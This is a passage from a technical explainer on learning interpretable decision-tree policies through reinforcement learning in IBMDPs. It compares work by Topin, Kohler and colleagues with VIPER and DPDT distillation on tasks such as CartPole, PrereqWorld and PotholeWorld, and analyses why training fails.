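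A query in an IBMDP, like listening, only gathers information. A teacher that sees the base state doesn't need to query, so it can't show the student which queries to make, or even that it should make any. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) also lists this inability to encourage pure information-gathering as a known failure of such teachers. Learning from such a teacher works best when the observations almost reveal the state, but at the start of an episode on the grid, the root observation leaves all four cells equally likely.

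Li and colleagues solve the problem by training the teacher and student together and repeatedly pulling the teacher's policy towards the student's, so that the student can always imitate it. They prove that, in an idealised version, the student's updates are equivalent to ordinary RL updates. This can make training more stable, but a student in a masked IBMDP would still face conflicts between hidden states, as any other memoryless learner would.

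VIPER also learns from an expert that sees the full state, but it avoids the problem of missing queries because its tree is not an agent in an IBMDP. The expert supplies only base actions, and CART chooses the tree's tests.

Another version of the door game shows a problem that does affect ordinary distillation. The player cannot listen, and the reward for choosing the correct door is 2 if it is the left door and 1 if it is the right. A student that copies the teacher picks each door half the time and averages 0.75, although always choosing left would average 1. A tree has the same problem when one leaf covers both situations. VIPER's weights help here. The difference between the best and worst action is 2 in one situation and 1 in the other, so examples of "left" appear twice as often as examples of "right" in the training data, and the leaf chooses left, the better action.

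## How does training fail in practice?

An NP-hard problem can still cause little trouble in ordinary tasks, so finding out how often these agents fail requires training them. The earliest evidence is in the appendix to the 2021 paper, where Topin and colleagues list settings they tried and dropped.

On the pothole road, PPO had difficulty with ten thresholds and did better with three. One possible reason is that queries make up a larger share of the available actions when there are more thresholds. The road has one feature and three lanes, so p = 10 gives ten queries and three moves. PPO's policy is roughly random at first, and a random policy makes about 3.3 queries per move with p = 10, compared with one with p = 3. Ten thresholds were not too many for episodic control on the same road, but it trained for a million episodes, or at least 67 million steps, while PPO trained for at most 3.2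 million steps.

PPO also found the optimal policy on the road less often with a query penalty of −0.01 than with none. Topin and colleagues do not specify which policy they counted as optimal. If they meant the one that earns the most reward on the road itself, the penalty may have made that policy a worse choice in the IBMDP, which would explain the lower success rate without any failure in PPO.

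For episodic control, the rule for choosing learning rates left only four pairs to try, from high to low. Training succeeded with the second pair on PrereqWorld and with the third on CartPole and the road environment, after the higher pairs had failed.

### Small tasks with a known best tree

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kohler and colleagues tested the method on tasks so small that they knew the best tree in advance. Each task has 16 points on a four-by-four grid, each in one of two classes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the right class and −1 for the wrong one, then receives a new point at random. With p = 1, a balanced tree of depth 2 classifies all 16 points correctly.

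The experiments used seven such tasks, with a discount factor of 0.99 for every action. ζ was set to 0.5 because this value gave the correct tree a wide lead over other policies. The correct tree earns a return of 66.5, while querying forever earns 50. Each class has eight points, so a single leaf is right half the time and earns 0 on average.

They trained modified versions of PPO and TRPO, both with a full-state critic, using two learning rates and five runs per task. Neither algorithm found the best tree consistently. Kohler and colleagues got the same result with modified DQN and PPO in *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off*, an earlier report on five tasks of the same kind.

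Hiding the base state can't explain these failures. The next point is random whatever the agent does, so with the base state hidden, the problem is an ordinary MDP over the bounds. Kohler and colleagues rewrote the five earlier tasks in that form, and tabular Q-learning and Sarsa still failed. Policy iteration, which uses a complete model instead of learning from samples, consistently found the best tree.

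### Replacing one part at a time

To locate the problem, Kohler and colleagues built an actor-critic method with no approximations. They used the known model to compute the Q-values and the policy gradient exactly, and they stored the policy as a table with one score for each action at each set of bounds. They then replaced one exact part at a time with a neural network.

| Policy | Q-values | Result |
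|---|---|---|
| table | exact | consistently finds the best tree |
| neural network | exact | settles on a poor policy after a few iterations |
| table | neural network | finds the best tree in some runs but misses it in many |

The first row shows that following the gradient with a masked policy can work on these tasks. (The exact version also forced a base action after a set number of queries, so it could not query forever. This makes it an imperfect comparison with the original PPO and TRPO runs.)

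A neural policy uses the same weights for all bounds, so an update at one set of bounds also changes its behaviour at others. This helps when similar inputs call for similar actions, but in a tree the right action may be a query at the root and a label one step below. Kohler and colleagues suspect that such a small, discrete set of inputs gives a network little to generalise from. A table is a practical alternative for small trees, because with two features, p = 1 and at most two queries in a row, the agent can reach only 17 sets of bounds.

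The critic's task is hard partly because the values it estimates are much larger than the differences between them. Under the best tree, the value is about 66.5, but a useless extra query lowers it by only 0.01 × 66.5 − 0.5, or about 0.17. A 1% error in the critic's estimate is four times as large as that difference, so a fairly accurate critic can still rank the actions wrongly.

### Collapse to a single leaf

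Modified PPO often ended with a policy that made no queries. Kohler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a query lowers the agent's return unless the agent knows how to use the answer, and at the start of training it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that one query divides a set of examples into two equal groups with different labels. A correct label earns a reward of 1, a wrong label earns −1, and each query subtracts 0.1. The best tree makes the query and earns 0.9 per example, while a single leaf earns 0 on average. But an untrained policy guesses the label even after the query, so it averages −0.1 if it queries first and 0 if it guesses straight away. Querying becomes the better choice only when the labels that follow it are right more than 55% of the time. Training therefore makes the query less likely at the root while it slowly improves the labels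 below, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

Once the query has become rare, recovery is slow. The gradient for an action's score is multiplied by the action's current probability, so the gradient for a query with a probability of 0.01 is one-fiftieth of what it would be at 0.5. The agent also rarely sees the bounds below the root, so it learns little about what to do there. If the tree needs two queries in a row and each has a probability of 0.01, the agent makes both on only one trip in 10,000.

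The exact method stagnated in this way and then recovered. Kohler and colleagues suggest that errors in a learned critic may make the stagnation too hard to escape. Their remedy, entropy-regularised policy iteration, mainly removes the factors that shrink the gradient for rare actions and rare bounds.

This explanation works best when ζ is negative, or positive but too small to make up for the discount. It fits the 16-point tasks less well. With ζ = 0.5, a query earns 0.5 immediately and a random label earns 0 on average, so the first exact gradient step makes queries more likely. If PPO collapsed to a single leaf on those tasks, something else must have started the collapse, perhaps an error in the critic.

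### Endless querying

The opposite failure is a policy that never stops making queries. In *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off*, Kohler and colleagues trained modified DQN and PPO on three standard classification datasets with six values of ζ from −1 to 1. The trees were either very small, with at most two tests on the Wine dataset, or very large, with up to 13 on Banknote. When ζ was 0.6 or more, the agents generally repeated queries forever.

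A short calculation shows why. If the agent labels examples with accuracy a, each label earns 2a − 1 on average, because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Each query earns ζ. A tree that labels every example with this accuracy therefore has a higher return than endless querying only if

2a − 1 > ζ,

and this holds for any discount factor. With ζ = 0.6, the tree must be right more than 80% of the time, and with ζ = 0.8, more than 90%. An agent that has not yet learned to classify well really does earn more by querying. If it then stops labelling, it also stops getting the experience that would improve its labels.

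On the 16-point tasks, ζ = 0.5 sets the threshold at 75%, and no one-test tree is right more often than that. An agent that queries forever therefore gains nothing by switching to a one-test tree and has to learn a better tree before its return rises.

Even a perfect tree may earn only slightly more than endless querying. With ζ = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, a depth-2 tree that never makes a mistake earns 86.6, while endless querying earns 80. When Kohler and colleagues trained modified PPO on two small datasets with the same ζ, it usually produced an infinite tree whose return was close to that of the best finite tree.

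A limit on consecutive queries prevents endless querying but does not prevent a collapse to a single leaf. Lowering ζ has a similar drawback, since it discourages endless querying but also penalizes early queries more. Both failures were common in CartPole when Kohler and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiments.

### Training runs on the grid

Kohler and colleagues ran their 2026 tests on a two-by-two grid, where the agent's actions affect what comes next, unlike in classification. They trained six algorithms that store everything in tables, so neural networks could not have caused any failure.

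Three of the algorithms are standard Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradient. Sarsa differs from Q-learning in that its target uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Each received the bounds in place of the state. The other three are asymmetric versions of the same algorithms. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa add the table U, whose input includes the base state.

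Each algorithm trained 10,000 times, 100 at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. The one-test tree is the best deterministic memoryless policy across almost all of this range, but no algorithm found it in a high proportion of runs. The most common result was a single leaf. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned a single leaf almost every time, although the one-test tree earns far more reward.

The layout of the grid probably contributes to this. Once the agent enters the goal cell, it stays there and earns 1 for every move. In a long episode, random exploration eventually takes the agent to the goal under almost any policy, and from then on it is always in the goal cell when it returns to the root observation. If more than half of its moves from the root happen there, a move earns more than 0.5 on average, so Q-learning rates it above a query and drops the query. It still has no basis for choosing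 one direction over another.

Results outside this range of ζ fit the same explanation. Kohler and colleagues write in their main text that the algorithms consistently learned the best policies there, which are a single leaf when ζ is negative and endless querying when it is above 1. In an appendix, where they measure how far each policy's return falls short of the best possible, they report consistent success only for endless querying. Both statements can be true if some of the single leaves chose the wrong action. A leaf that always goes left collects rewards only when the agent starts in the goal cell, so it earns 25 on average, about half as much as a leaf that always goes right or down.

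The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the standard versions, but still not reliably. U lets them learn which direction leads to the goal, but it doesn't remove the incentive to skip the query. The third variant, asymmetric policy gradient, lacks this advantage because, according to its pseudocode, it averages the returns that followed each action at each set of bounds and never uses the base state.

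### How much depends on the settings

All those runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and, where it applied, an exploration rate of 0.3. Kohler and colleagues then fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the settings. For Q-learning and Sarsa, they combined six exploration schedules, four learning rates, two kinds of starting values and four strengths of eligibility trace, which passes each reward back over several earlier steps. This gave 192 combinations for each standard version and 768 for each asymmetric one, which has two learning rates. Each combination had ten runs of a million steps.

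Standard Q-learning found the one-test tree in about 3% of its runs. When it could see the full state, either in the original grid or in the IBMDP, it found the best policy for that problem in about 50%. (The text describes dividing the number of successes by the number of combinations, not the number of runs. Taken literally, this would make every rate ten times too high, but the ratio between them would be the same.)

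Even 50% is low for a problem with four states. The sweep deliberately included many poor settings, which lowered both averages. Elsewhere in the same paper, Q-learning with ordinary settings consistently solved this grid within 10,000 steps. The difference between 3% and 50% is good evidence that hiding the state makes the grid much harder for Q-learning, but neither figure is an estimate of how often a well-tuned algorithm would succeed.

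The best settings did far better than the averages. Asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each had a combination that found the one-test tree in all ten runs, while the best combination for policy gradient succeeded in four. These results show that the first two algorithms can learn the right tree on this grid, but they don't prove that those settings are reliable. A setting that works 80% of the time would succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine, and there were 768 combinations to choose from.

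Both winning combinations began with completely random actions and gradually reduced the randomness. Neither used eligibility traces, although Sarsa with traces had a good record in earlier work on memoryless policies. (The printed list of exploration schedules gives one schedule twice and omits the winning one, which is presumably a misprint.)

The learning rates followed no common pattern. For Q-learning, U's learning rate was ten times Q's, in line with the 2021 advice that U should be faster. But for Sarsa, Q's rate was twenty times U's. These results give little guidance about which rates to try on a new task.

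The success rates also come from a single tiny grid with one discount factor, 0.99, for both moves and queries. With undiscounted queries and a small penalty, the agent would gain much less by skipping a query, so the rates could be higher. A larger task could lower them, since the agent would have to learn about many more sets of bounds.

On a real task, the user doesn't know the best tree, so they can't count how many runs succeed. But testing an extracted tree in the original task takes little compute, so the user can train many times and keep the tree with the highest return. If half of all runs succeed, five runs give a better than 95% chance of at least one good tree. If only 3% succeed, reaching that chance takes about 100 runs. At a million steps per run, that is 100 million steps for a grid task with only 804 different trees, few enough to test one by one.

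## Why is the problem easier for classification?

The label a classifier gives one example doesn't change which example comes next, whereas an agent's moves on the grid affect which cell it will be in when it makes its next query. This difference removes most of the trouble that hidden states cause.

### A labelled dataset as an MDP

Kohler and colleagues turn a labelled dataset into a base MDP. Each example is a state, and each possible label is an action. After every action, the MDP draws the next example at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the label the agent chose. A correct label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, although the 2026 paper uses 1 and 0.

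A policy in this MDP is a classifier. A classifier with accuracy a has return (2a − 1)/(1 − γ), so the policy with the highest return is the most accurate classifier. Adding bounds and queries to the MDP produces an IBMDP as before, and a policy that depends only on the bounds is a classification tree.

### Why the bounds are enough

In a masked IBMDP, the agent doesn't know which example it is labelling. But whenever it sees a given set of bounds, the hidden example is equally likely to be any of those that lie within them. The proof follows an episode step by step:

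1. At the start, the MDP has drawn an example at random and the bounds are at their widest. Every example lies within them and all are equally likely.
2. A query leaves the example unchanged, and its result rules out the examples on the other side of the threshold. Those that remain are still equally likely, and they are exactly the ones within the new bounds.
3. A label resets the bounds and makes the MDP draw a new example at random, so the agent is back at step 1.

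In classification, the policy affects which bounds the agent visits, but not how likely each example is once the agent is there. That probability is always one divided by the number of examples within the bounds. In a control task, each hidden state's share of the visits to an observation changes with the policy.

The bounds can therefore serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, whose rewards and probabilities come from counting examples:

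- **A label** earns the average reward it would get on the examples within the bounds, and leads to the root observation.
- **A query** earns ζ and leads to the two possible new sets of bounds, with probabilities equal to the shares of examples on each side.

Kohler and colleagues prove that every policy that sees only the bounds has the same return in this MDP as in the original IBMDP.

A small task from Kohler and colleagues (2026) shows how this works. It has one example at the centre of each cell of the two-by-two grid. The two on the left have one label, say green, and the two on the right have the other, red. The queries are x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, and a right label earns 1 and a wrong one 0. These are four of the nine possible sets of bounds:

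| Bounds | Examples inside | Reward for "green" | Reward for "red" | Result of querying x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | 2 green, 2 red | ½ | ½ | x ≤ 1 or x > 1, each with probability ½ |
| x ≤ 1 | 2 green | 1 | 0 | no change |
| x > 1 | 2 red | 0 | 1 | no change |
| y ≤ 1 | 1 green, 1 red | ½ | ½ | either half, each with probability ½ |

With ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the tree that tests x ≤ 1 is worth 74.87 at the root. If the agent skipped the query once, guessed a label and then returned to the tree, it would get 0.5 + 0.99 × 74.87 = 74.62. Querying is better by 0.25, and this figure doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved so far. On the grid, the result of the same comparison depended on how often the agent was in the bottom-left cell.

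This removes several of the earlier difficulties. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best in every state at once, so randomizing can't improve on the best tree. Memory doesn't help either, because the bounds already contain everything the agent could know about the current example. Q-learning again has its usual convergence guarantee, and the full-state critic is no longer necessary.

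### Where the proof fails on the grid

The proof fails at step 3. A move on the grid also resets the bounds, but it doesn't put the agent in a random cell. A move to the right leaves it in the right-hand column, and a move down leaves it in the bottom row. The agent gets the same observation after either move, even though the cells it is likely to be in differ.

So a move at the root has no single reward to enter in the table. The average reward equals the chance that the agent is in the goal cell, which is ¼ at the start, ½ after one move to the right, and close to 1 once it has followed the one-test tree for a while.

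Assuming that all four cells are always equally likely would give an MDP that is easy to solve but describes a different task. Every move at the root would earn ¼ and lead back to the root, so moving right would be no better than moving left.

### Averaging past estimates

Once the problem is an ordinary MDP, any standard planning method can solve it if the number of bounds is manageable. Ordinary policy iteration alternates between computing the Q-values of the current policy and switching to the action with the highest Q-value in each state. This works well when the Q-values are exact, but when they are noisy, a single bad estimate can cause the algorithm to replace a good action with a poor one.

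Kohler and colleagues use entropy-regularised policy iteration, which changes the policy more gradually. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions. After k rounds, the probability of action a at bounds o is proportional to

exp( η [Q₁(o, a) + Q₂(o, a) + … + Q_k(o, a)] ),

where Q₁ to Q_k are the estimates from all the rounds so far and η is a step size. Each estimate is an average over the examples within the bounds, which is where the method relies on the proof above.

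Summing the estimates reduces the effect of noise because random errors partly cancel while real differences add up. In the 16-point tasks, a 1% error in the critic (about 0.67) can hide the loss from a useless query (about 0.17). If that loss stays the same for 100 rounds, it adds up to 17, while independent errors of 0.67 typically add up to only 0.67 × √100 = 6.7. Summing does not help if the critic is consistently biased, because its error would then grow as fast as the real difference.

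In their tests on those tasks, this method was much more robust to noisy Q-functions than the ordinary gradient. Combining it with deep RL is usually awkward because the algorithm would have to keep every past Q-network. Here the policy depends only on the bounds, so one table of running totals is enough.

The method also comes with a guarantee. If the Q-values are exact, then after K rounds the best policy so far falls short of the best tree's return by at most

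(R_max − R_min) × √(log |A| / 2K) / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, including queries, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. (The paper prints an exponent of 1.5 in place of 2, but choosing the best η in the last step of its proof gives 2.)

The limit on the gap shrinks towards zero as K grows and depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The wine dataset used below has 16 actions, made up of 13 queries and three labels. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 23,500/√K. Returns can differ by at most 200, so the limit is uninformative until K reaches about 14,000, and guaranteeing a gap of 1 takes over 500 million rounds. Each round must also update every set of bounds, which the formula doesn't account for.

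The resulting policy is stochastic, but for classification, unlike on the grid, extracting a tree from it doesn't make it worse. Kohler and colleagues prove that taking the action with the highest Q-value at each set of bounds gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the stochastic one.

### Iris and wine

They tested the new method on two small datasets, each with three classes. Iris has 150 examples and 4 features, and wine has 178 examples and 13 features. They set p = 1 and tried 11 values of ζ from −1 to 1. They then ran modified PPO with three of those values on each dataset, choosing values for which the new method had produced different trees.

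The new method's return was higher than PPO's in every case, even at ζ = 0.8, where PPO's endless querying came close.

The comparison with CART is less direct because CART ignores ζ and can choose finer thresholds, so the shapes of the trees are more informative than their accuracy. On iris, raising ζ added tests to the same basic tree, so Kohler and colleagues conclude that a greedy method like CART would have handled the trade-off just as well. On wine, the trees for ζ = −0.6 and ζ = 0.8 had no features in common. The best small tree was not the top of the best larger one, so a method that adds one test at a time can miss the best larger tree. CART split on the same feature at depths 1 and 2.

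In an earlier report, Kohler and colleagues kept the neural network but dropped the full-state critic. They trained an ordinary DQN on the bounds alone and made it choose a label once it reached a depth limit. This method beat modified DQN and PPO on the small benchmark tasks. On wine and two other datasets, it found trees with 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 tests, while the modified algorithms had produced mostly very small or very large ones. The modified algorithms had no depth limit, so some of this improvement may come from the limit rather than the simpler training.

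### Why did the 2023 and 2026 tests disagree?

Kohler and colleagues (2026) trained tabular Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradient on the four-example task above, with 200 values of ζ between 0 and 1. All three consistently found the best tree. On the grid, which has the same positions, queries and discount factor, the same algorithms mostly returned a single leaf. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that partial observability is the main obstacle to learning trees for control tasks.

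The comparison is close but not perfect. The classification task has two labels while the grid has four moves, so there are 262,144 possible policies instead of about 10 million. In classification, one query is also enough to get every label right immediately, whereas on the grid the benefit of a good move may come only several steps later.

Partial observability cannot explain why modified PPO, TRPO and DQN were unreliable on the 16-point tasks in the 2023 results, because those tasks are also classification. The tests that replaced exact parts with neural networks suggest that approximation error was the cause.

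That doesn't explain why tabular Q-learning and Sarsa, which use no neural network, failed on 16-point tasks. Neither paper discusses this difference, but the tasks suggest an explanation. One query raises the accuracy from 50% to 100% in the four-example task, but to 75% at most in the 16-point tasks. At ζ = 0.5, a one-query tree with 75% accuracy is no better than querying forever, so the agent has to find both levels of the right tree by exploring.

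The reward scales differ too, but that alone doesn't explain the result. Changing the rewards from 1 and −1 to 1 and 0 turns the 2023 value of ζ = 0.5 into 0.75. The 2026 test covered values that high, and the algorithms still succeeded.

Hidden states, approximation error and difficult exploration can each make training fail on their own. Classification removes only the hidden states. Exact policy iteration avoids the other two problems, which is why it consistently found the best trees in 2023, but it has to process every set of bounds.

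### The cost of more features and thresholds

The maximum of (2np)ᴹ sets of bounds after M queries grows quickly. These are the figures for wine, with its 13 features:

| Thresholds per feature (p) | Queries (M) | Maximum number of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26² = 676 |
| 1 | 4 | 26⁴ = 456,976 |
| 9 | 2 | 234² = 54,756 |
| 9 | 4 | 234⁴ ≈ 3.0 billion |

The true numbers are lower because the agent can often reach the same bounds by making its queries in a different order. With p = 1 and M = 2, only 364 of the 676 are distinct. Even after this correction, more than 75 million remain in the last row, which is for a dataset of 178 examples and trees of depth 4. Kohler and colleagues found that policy iteration became impractical as the number of features and the depth grew. For larger problems, they suggest deep RL or Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only promising sequences of actions.

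### Splitting the data instead of questioning one example

*Breiman meets Bellman* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) changes the formulation so that the agent starts with the whole dataset and decides how to split it, instead of labelling one example after another.

A state is now a subset of the examples together with its depth in the tree. The agent can assign a label to the whole subset, which ends the episode, or split it with a test. A split incurs a penalty of α and leads to one of the two smaller subsets, each with a probability equal to its share of the examples being split. The penalty for a label is the fraction of the subset it misclassifies. Penalties are not discounted, and a depth limit D caps the number of splits in an episode.

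The policy's return is then exactly

−(fraction of examples misclassified + α × average number of tests per example).

This is close to the MDP over bounds, since each set of bounds also defines a subset of the data, and α has the same role as a negative ζ. But the agent can't query forever, the discount no longer distorts the trade-off between tests and accuracy, and the tests don't have to come from a fixed list of fractions.

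Considering every possible test would still be too slow. With N examples and n features, there are up to N × n candidates at each node. The algorithm, called Dynamic Programming Decision Trees (DPDT), considers only a few:

1. Run CART on the current subset to get a small tree.
2. Take all the tests in that tree as candidates for this node.
3. Split the subset with each candidate, and repeat the process on the resulting subsets until the depth limit.
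4. Work backwards from the leaves, choosing the candidate or label with the highest return at each node.

If CART supplies up to B candidate splits at each node, the number of states grows as (2B)ᴰ for trees of depth D. With B = 1, the result is the greedy tree. Kohler and colleagues prove that with more candidates, the result is never worse on the training objective than CART's tree or any pruned version of it.

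DPDT can also do strictly better than CART. Suppose that examples fill a square, with one class in the top-left and bottom-right quarters and the other class in the remaining two. Any single cut leaves an equal mix of classes on both sides, so CART chooses its first test almost at random. Its second test, at right angles to the first, correctly cuts the square in half, but the tree has then reached its depth limit and CART can't make up for the poor first test. DPDT considers both tests for the root. With the second test there, one more test in each half separates the classes perfectly, so DPDT keeps that tree.

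The authors compared methods on 16 datasets, with trees of depth 3. These are the training accuracies for five of them, using the larger of two DPDT settings:

| Dataset | CART | DPDT | Best possible tree | Modified DQN (mean of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 71.5% |
| bean | 77.7% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 18.2% |
| segment | 57.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 13.7% |
| bank | 93.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 49.6% |
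| wilt | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

DPDT was within two percentage points of the best possible tree on all 16 datasets. It evaluated about 8,000 to 28,000 candidate splits, while the exact solver needed 60,000 to 900 million. Modified DQN on an IBMDP did worse than CART on every dataset. Modified DQN optimises a slightly different objective, but the gaps are far too large for this difference to be the main reason.

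A better fit to the training data helps less on new data. In a standard benchmark with trees of depth 5 or less, DPDT had the highest test accuracy after each method's settings were tuned. With default settings, its depth-5 trees fitted the training data at least as well as CART's on all 18 regression datasets, but had lower test scores on five of them. On a dataset of 5 million network connections, with trees of depth 10, DPDT scored 91.30% against CART's 91.29% and took more than 13 times as long.

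DPDT works because it can solve each part of the tree separately. Once a test has divided the data, the best label for the left subset doesn't depend on what the tree does with the right one. A control task has no fixed dataset to divide. Both the states that reach a leaf and the value of an action depend on the actions at all the other leaves. On the grid, moving right when x ≤ 1 has a high value if the tree then moves down when x > 1. If the tree keeps moving right instead, that action has no value from the top-left cell.

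Distillation turns fitting the tree into an ordinary classification problem, because in each round of DAgger or VIPER the expert's actions are labels for a fixed set of states. Kohler and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this could be an intermediate step towards control tasks. DPDT could then replace CART for choosing the tests, but the usual drawbacks of copying an expert would remain.

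## Are the trees smaller or better than distilled ones?

Topin and colleagues compared trees learned in IBMDPs with VIPER's trees on three tasks to measure how much the drawbacks of copying an expert matter. In 2026, Kohler and colleagues repeated the comparison on one of those tasks, CartPole, and got very different results.

### The three tasks

A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, the cart goes too far to one side, or 200 steps have passed, so the highest possible return is 200. Every method was limited to trees of depth 2 or less.

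In PrereqWorld, the agent has to make a goal item. Some items need others as ingredients, and making an item uses up its ingredients. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item, and each action tries to make one. The action that makes the goal earns 0 and ends the episode, while every other action earns −1. The main comparison used seven items, numbered 0 to 6. The goal, item 0, needs items 1 and 2. Item 1 needs item 5, and item 2 needs item 4. The agent must make these four items before the goal, so the best return is −4. Items 3 and 6 don't help make the goal.

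PotholeWorld is the three-lane road from earlier sections. The only feature is the agent's position, and each action picks a lane and moves the agent forward by a random distance between 0.5 and 1. Lane one has no potholes, and hitting a pothole in either of the other two subtracts 5 from the reward. A perfect driver scores 50 and one who never leaves lane one scores 45, so hitting one pothole loses as much reward as driving the whole road in lane one.

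### The 2021 results

Topin and colleagues tested three versions of their procedure, CUSTARD (Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain), against VIPER with two experts. The experts were a DQN and a policy from backward induction, which calculates the best actions from a full model of the task. The table gives averages over 50 trials, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | VIPER, DQN expert | VIPER, backward induction | CUSTARD, DQN | CUSTARD, PPO | CUSTARD, episodic control |
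|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole return | 200.00 (0.00) | 200.00 (0.00) | 198.72 (4.74) | 199.32 (3.23) | 200.00 (0.00) |
| PrereqWorld return | −4.00 (0.00) | −4.00 (0.00) | −4.08 (0.34) | −4.04 (0.20) | −4.00 (0.00) |
| PrereqWorld depth | 5.70 (0.62) | 6.00 (0.00) | 4.28 (0.67) | 4.16 (0.47) | 3.92 (0.27) |
| PotholeWorld return | 46.30 (0.39) | 46.31 (1.32) | 46.92 (2.14) | 45.39 (0.42) | 49.18 (1.04) |
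| PotholeWorld depth | 6.00 (0.61) | 9.18 (1.08) | 5.36 (1.41) | 1.04 (0.75) | 9.74 (0.49) |

All five methods performed perfectly or nearly so on CartPole, and the depth limit rules out comparing tree sizes. But the training budgets were very unequal. VIPER's DQN expert trained on CartPole for 100,000 steps, while the DQN version of CUSTARD trained for a million episodes.

### Why were the PrereqWorld trees smaller?

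On PrereqWorld, CUSTARD reduced the depth from about 6 to about 4 with almost no loss of return. For example, PPO's average return of −4.04 is consistent with 48 perfect trees and two that take one extra step each.

The list of ingredients is enough to work out how small a perfect tree can be. The agent needs five different actions to reach the goal, so the tree needs at least five leaves and a depth of at least 3. A tree of that depth exists:

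- If the agent lacks item 1, test for item 5. Make item 1 if it has item 5, and item 5 if it doesn't.
- If the agent has item 1, test for item 2. If it has item 2, make the goal.
- If it has item 1 but not item 2, test for item 4. Make item 2 if it has item 4, and item 4 if it doesn't.

CUSTARD's trees were therefore usually one level deeper than necessary. The figures for episodic control are consistent with 46 trees of depth 4 and four of depth 3. The small query penalty helps explain this. An agent that starts with no items makes 12 queries per episode with the depth-3 tree and 14 with a depth-4 tree that tests one item after another, so at ζ = −0.01 the deeper tree loses only 0.02 in reward.

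VIPER's depth of 6 probably results from ties between the expert's best actions. The agent can hold six items besides the goal, and testing for the same item twice is pointless, so a path with six tests must include items 3 and 6, which are useless. An agent that has none of items 1, 2, 4 and 5 can start equally well with item 4 or item 5. Topin and colleagues had backward induction break such ties at random on this task, so the choice can differ between two states that differ only in whether the agent has item 3. A tree that copies both choices has to test for item 3.

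If the expert instead always made the lower-numbered item when two were equally good, its choices would depend only on items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a tree of depth 4 could copy them exactly. Most of the difference in depth might then disappear.

Topin and colleagues also varied the number of items, up to ten, and compared trees that VIPER distilled from a backward-induction policy with trees that CUSTARD learned using episodic control, in 50 trials each. The two methods earned the same average reward. From four items upwards, CUSTARD's trees were smaller in both depth and number of nodes, and the gap widened as items were added. Topin and colleagues attribute this to needless detail in the unrestricted expert's policy, which they say increases as the state space grows.

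The tie-breaking explanation fits these results too. Item 3, the first useless item, first appears in the four-item version. In the ten-item version, items 3, 6 and 9 are useless. Nobody has repeated the test with an expert that breaks ties consistently, so it is unknown how much of the saving would remain.

CUSTARD's smaller trees also took a lot of training. The ten-item task has only 1,024 possible states, but episodic control used 2,000 training episodes for each, or just over two million in total.

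Depth and node count are only indirect measures of how easy a tree is to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* criticises the 2021 paper and the VIPER paper for comparing policies of one type on the assumption that fewer parameters make a policy more interpretable. Topin and colleagues did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

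### Higher returns on the pothole road

CUSTARD's best return on PotholeWorld, 49.18, is well above VIPER's best. But the trees that achieved it were the deepest in the table, and they were learned with episodic control, which uses no neural network. The result therefore supports learning trees directly, but it isn't evidence that doing so produces smaller trees or that deep RL helps.

The two deep RL versions did much less well. DQN earned 0.62 more than VIPER with a DQN expert, about twice the standard error of that difference, and its trees were slightly shallower. PPO barely beat the clean lane. It could choose among only three thresholds at each node, so the first test had to be at 12.5, 25 or 37.5. Each part of the road on either side of such a test contains at least two potholes in lane two and at least two in lane three. Leaving lane one for a whole part therefore costs at least 10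 in potholes and can gain at most 5, so no tree with a single test could improve on driving in lane one. (PPO's extra 0.39 may even come from the last move. If the agent earns the full distance when that move takes it past 50, lane one alone is worth about 45.35.)

Topin and colleagues list the positions of all 34 potholes, so these trees can be compared with better ones. An agent that avoids every pothole and never uses lane one has to change lanes 17 times. It always has room to do so, because every pothole is more than 1 unit from the next and no move is longer than 1. The perfect policy therefore needs 18 leaves, which fit in a tree of depth 5. All the methods fell well short of this policy, including those that used trees of depth 9 or more.

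Even a tree of depth 2 can do well:

| Position | Lane |
|---|---|
| up to 2.09 | two |
| 2.09 to 4.53 | one |
| 4.53 to 16.45 | three |
| beyond 16.45 | one |

It uses two clear stretches near the start of the road, where lanes two and three are safe for a while, and earns about 46.4, slightly more than VIPER's trees earned on average at depths 6 and 9.

The trees from VIPER with backward induction lost 3.7 points per episode compared with perfect driving, equivalent to hitting about three potholes every four episodes. Lack of space can't explain this loss, because a tree of depth 9 has room for hundreds of leaves. The thresholds were probably slightly wrong. One of the 17 lane changes, for instance, needs a threshold within a stretch only 0.06 units wide.

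### Limiting the depth on the pothole road

Topin and colleagues also limited tree depth on PotholeWorld in a separate test, again comparing CUSTARD using episodic control with VIPER's copies of a backward induction policy, over 50 trials per depth. CUSTARD consistently earned more reward. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD used lane one, while VIPER still trained its tree to imitate the expert, and the tree did badly.

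Given the pothole positions, VIPER could not have done well at small depths. A perfect driver never needs lane one, so the expert never demonstrates it, and VIPER can only put lanes two and three in the leaves. A depth-3 tree limited to those lanes has at most eight leaves, so it must hit at least five potholes and can't earn more than 25. The maximum rises to 45 at depth 4 and 50 at depth 5. A single leaf that always chooses lane one earns 45.

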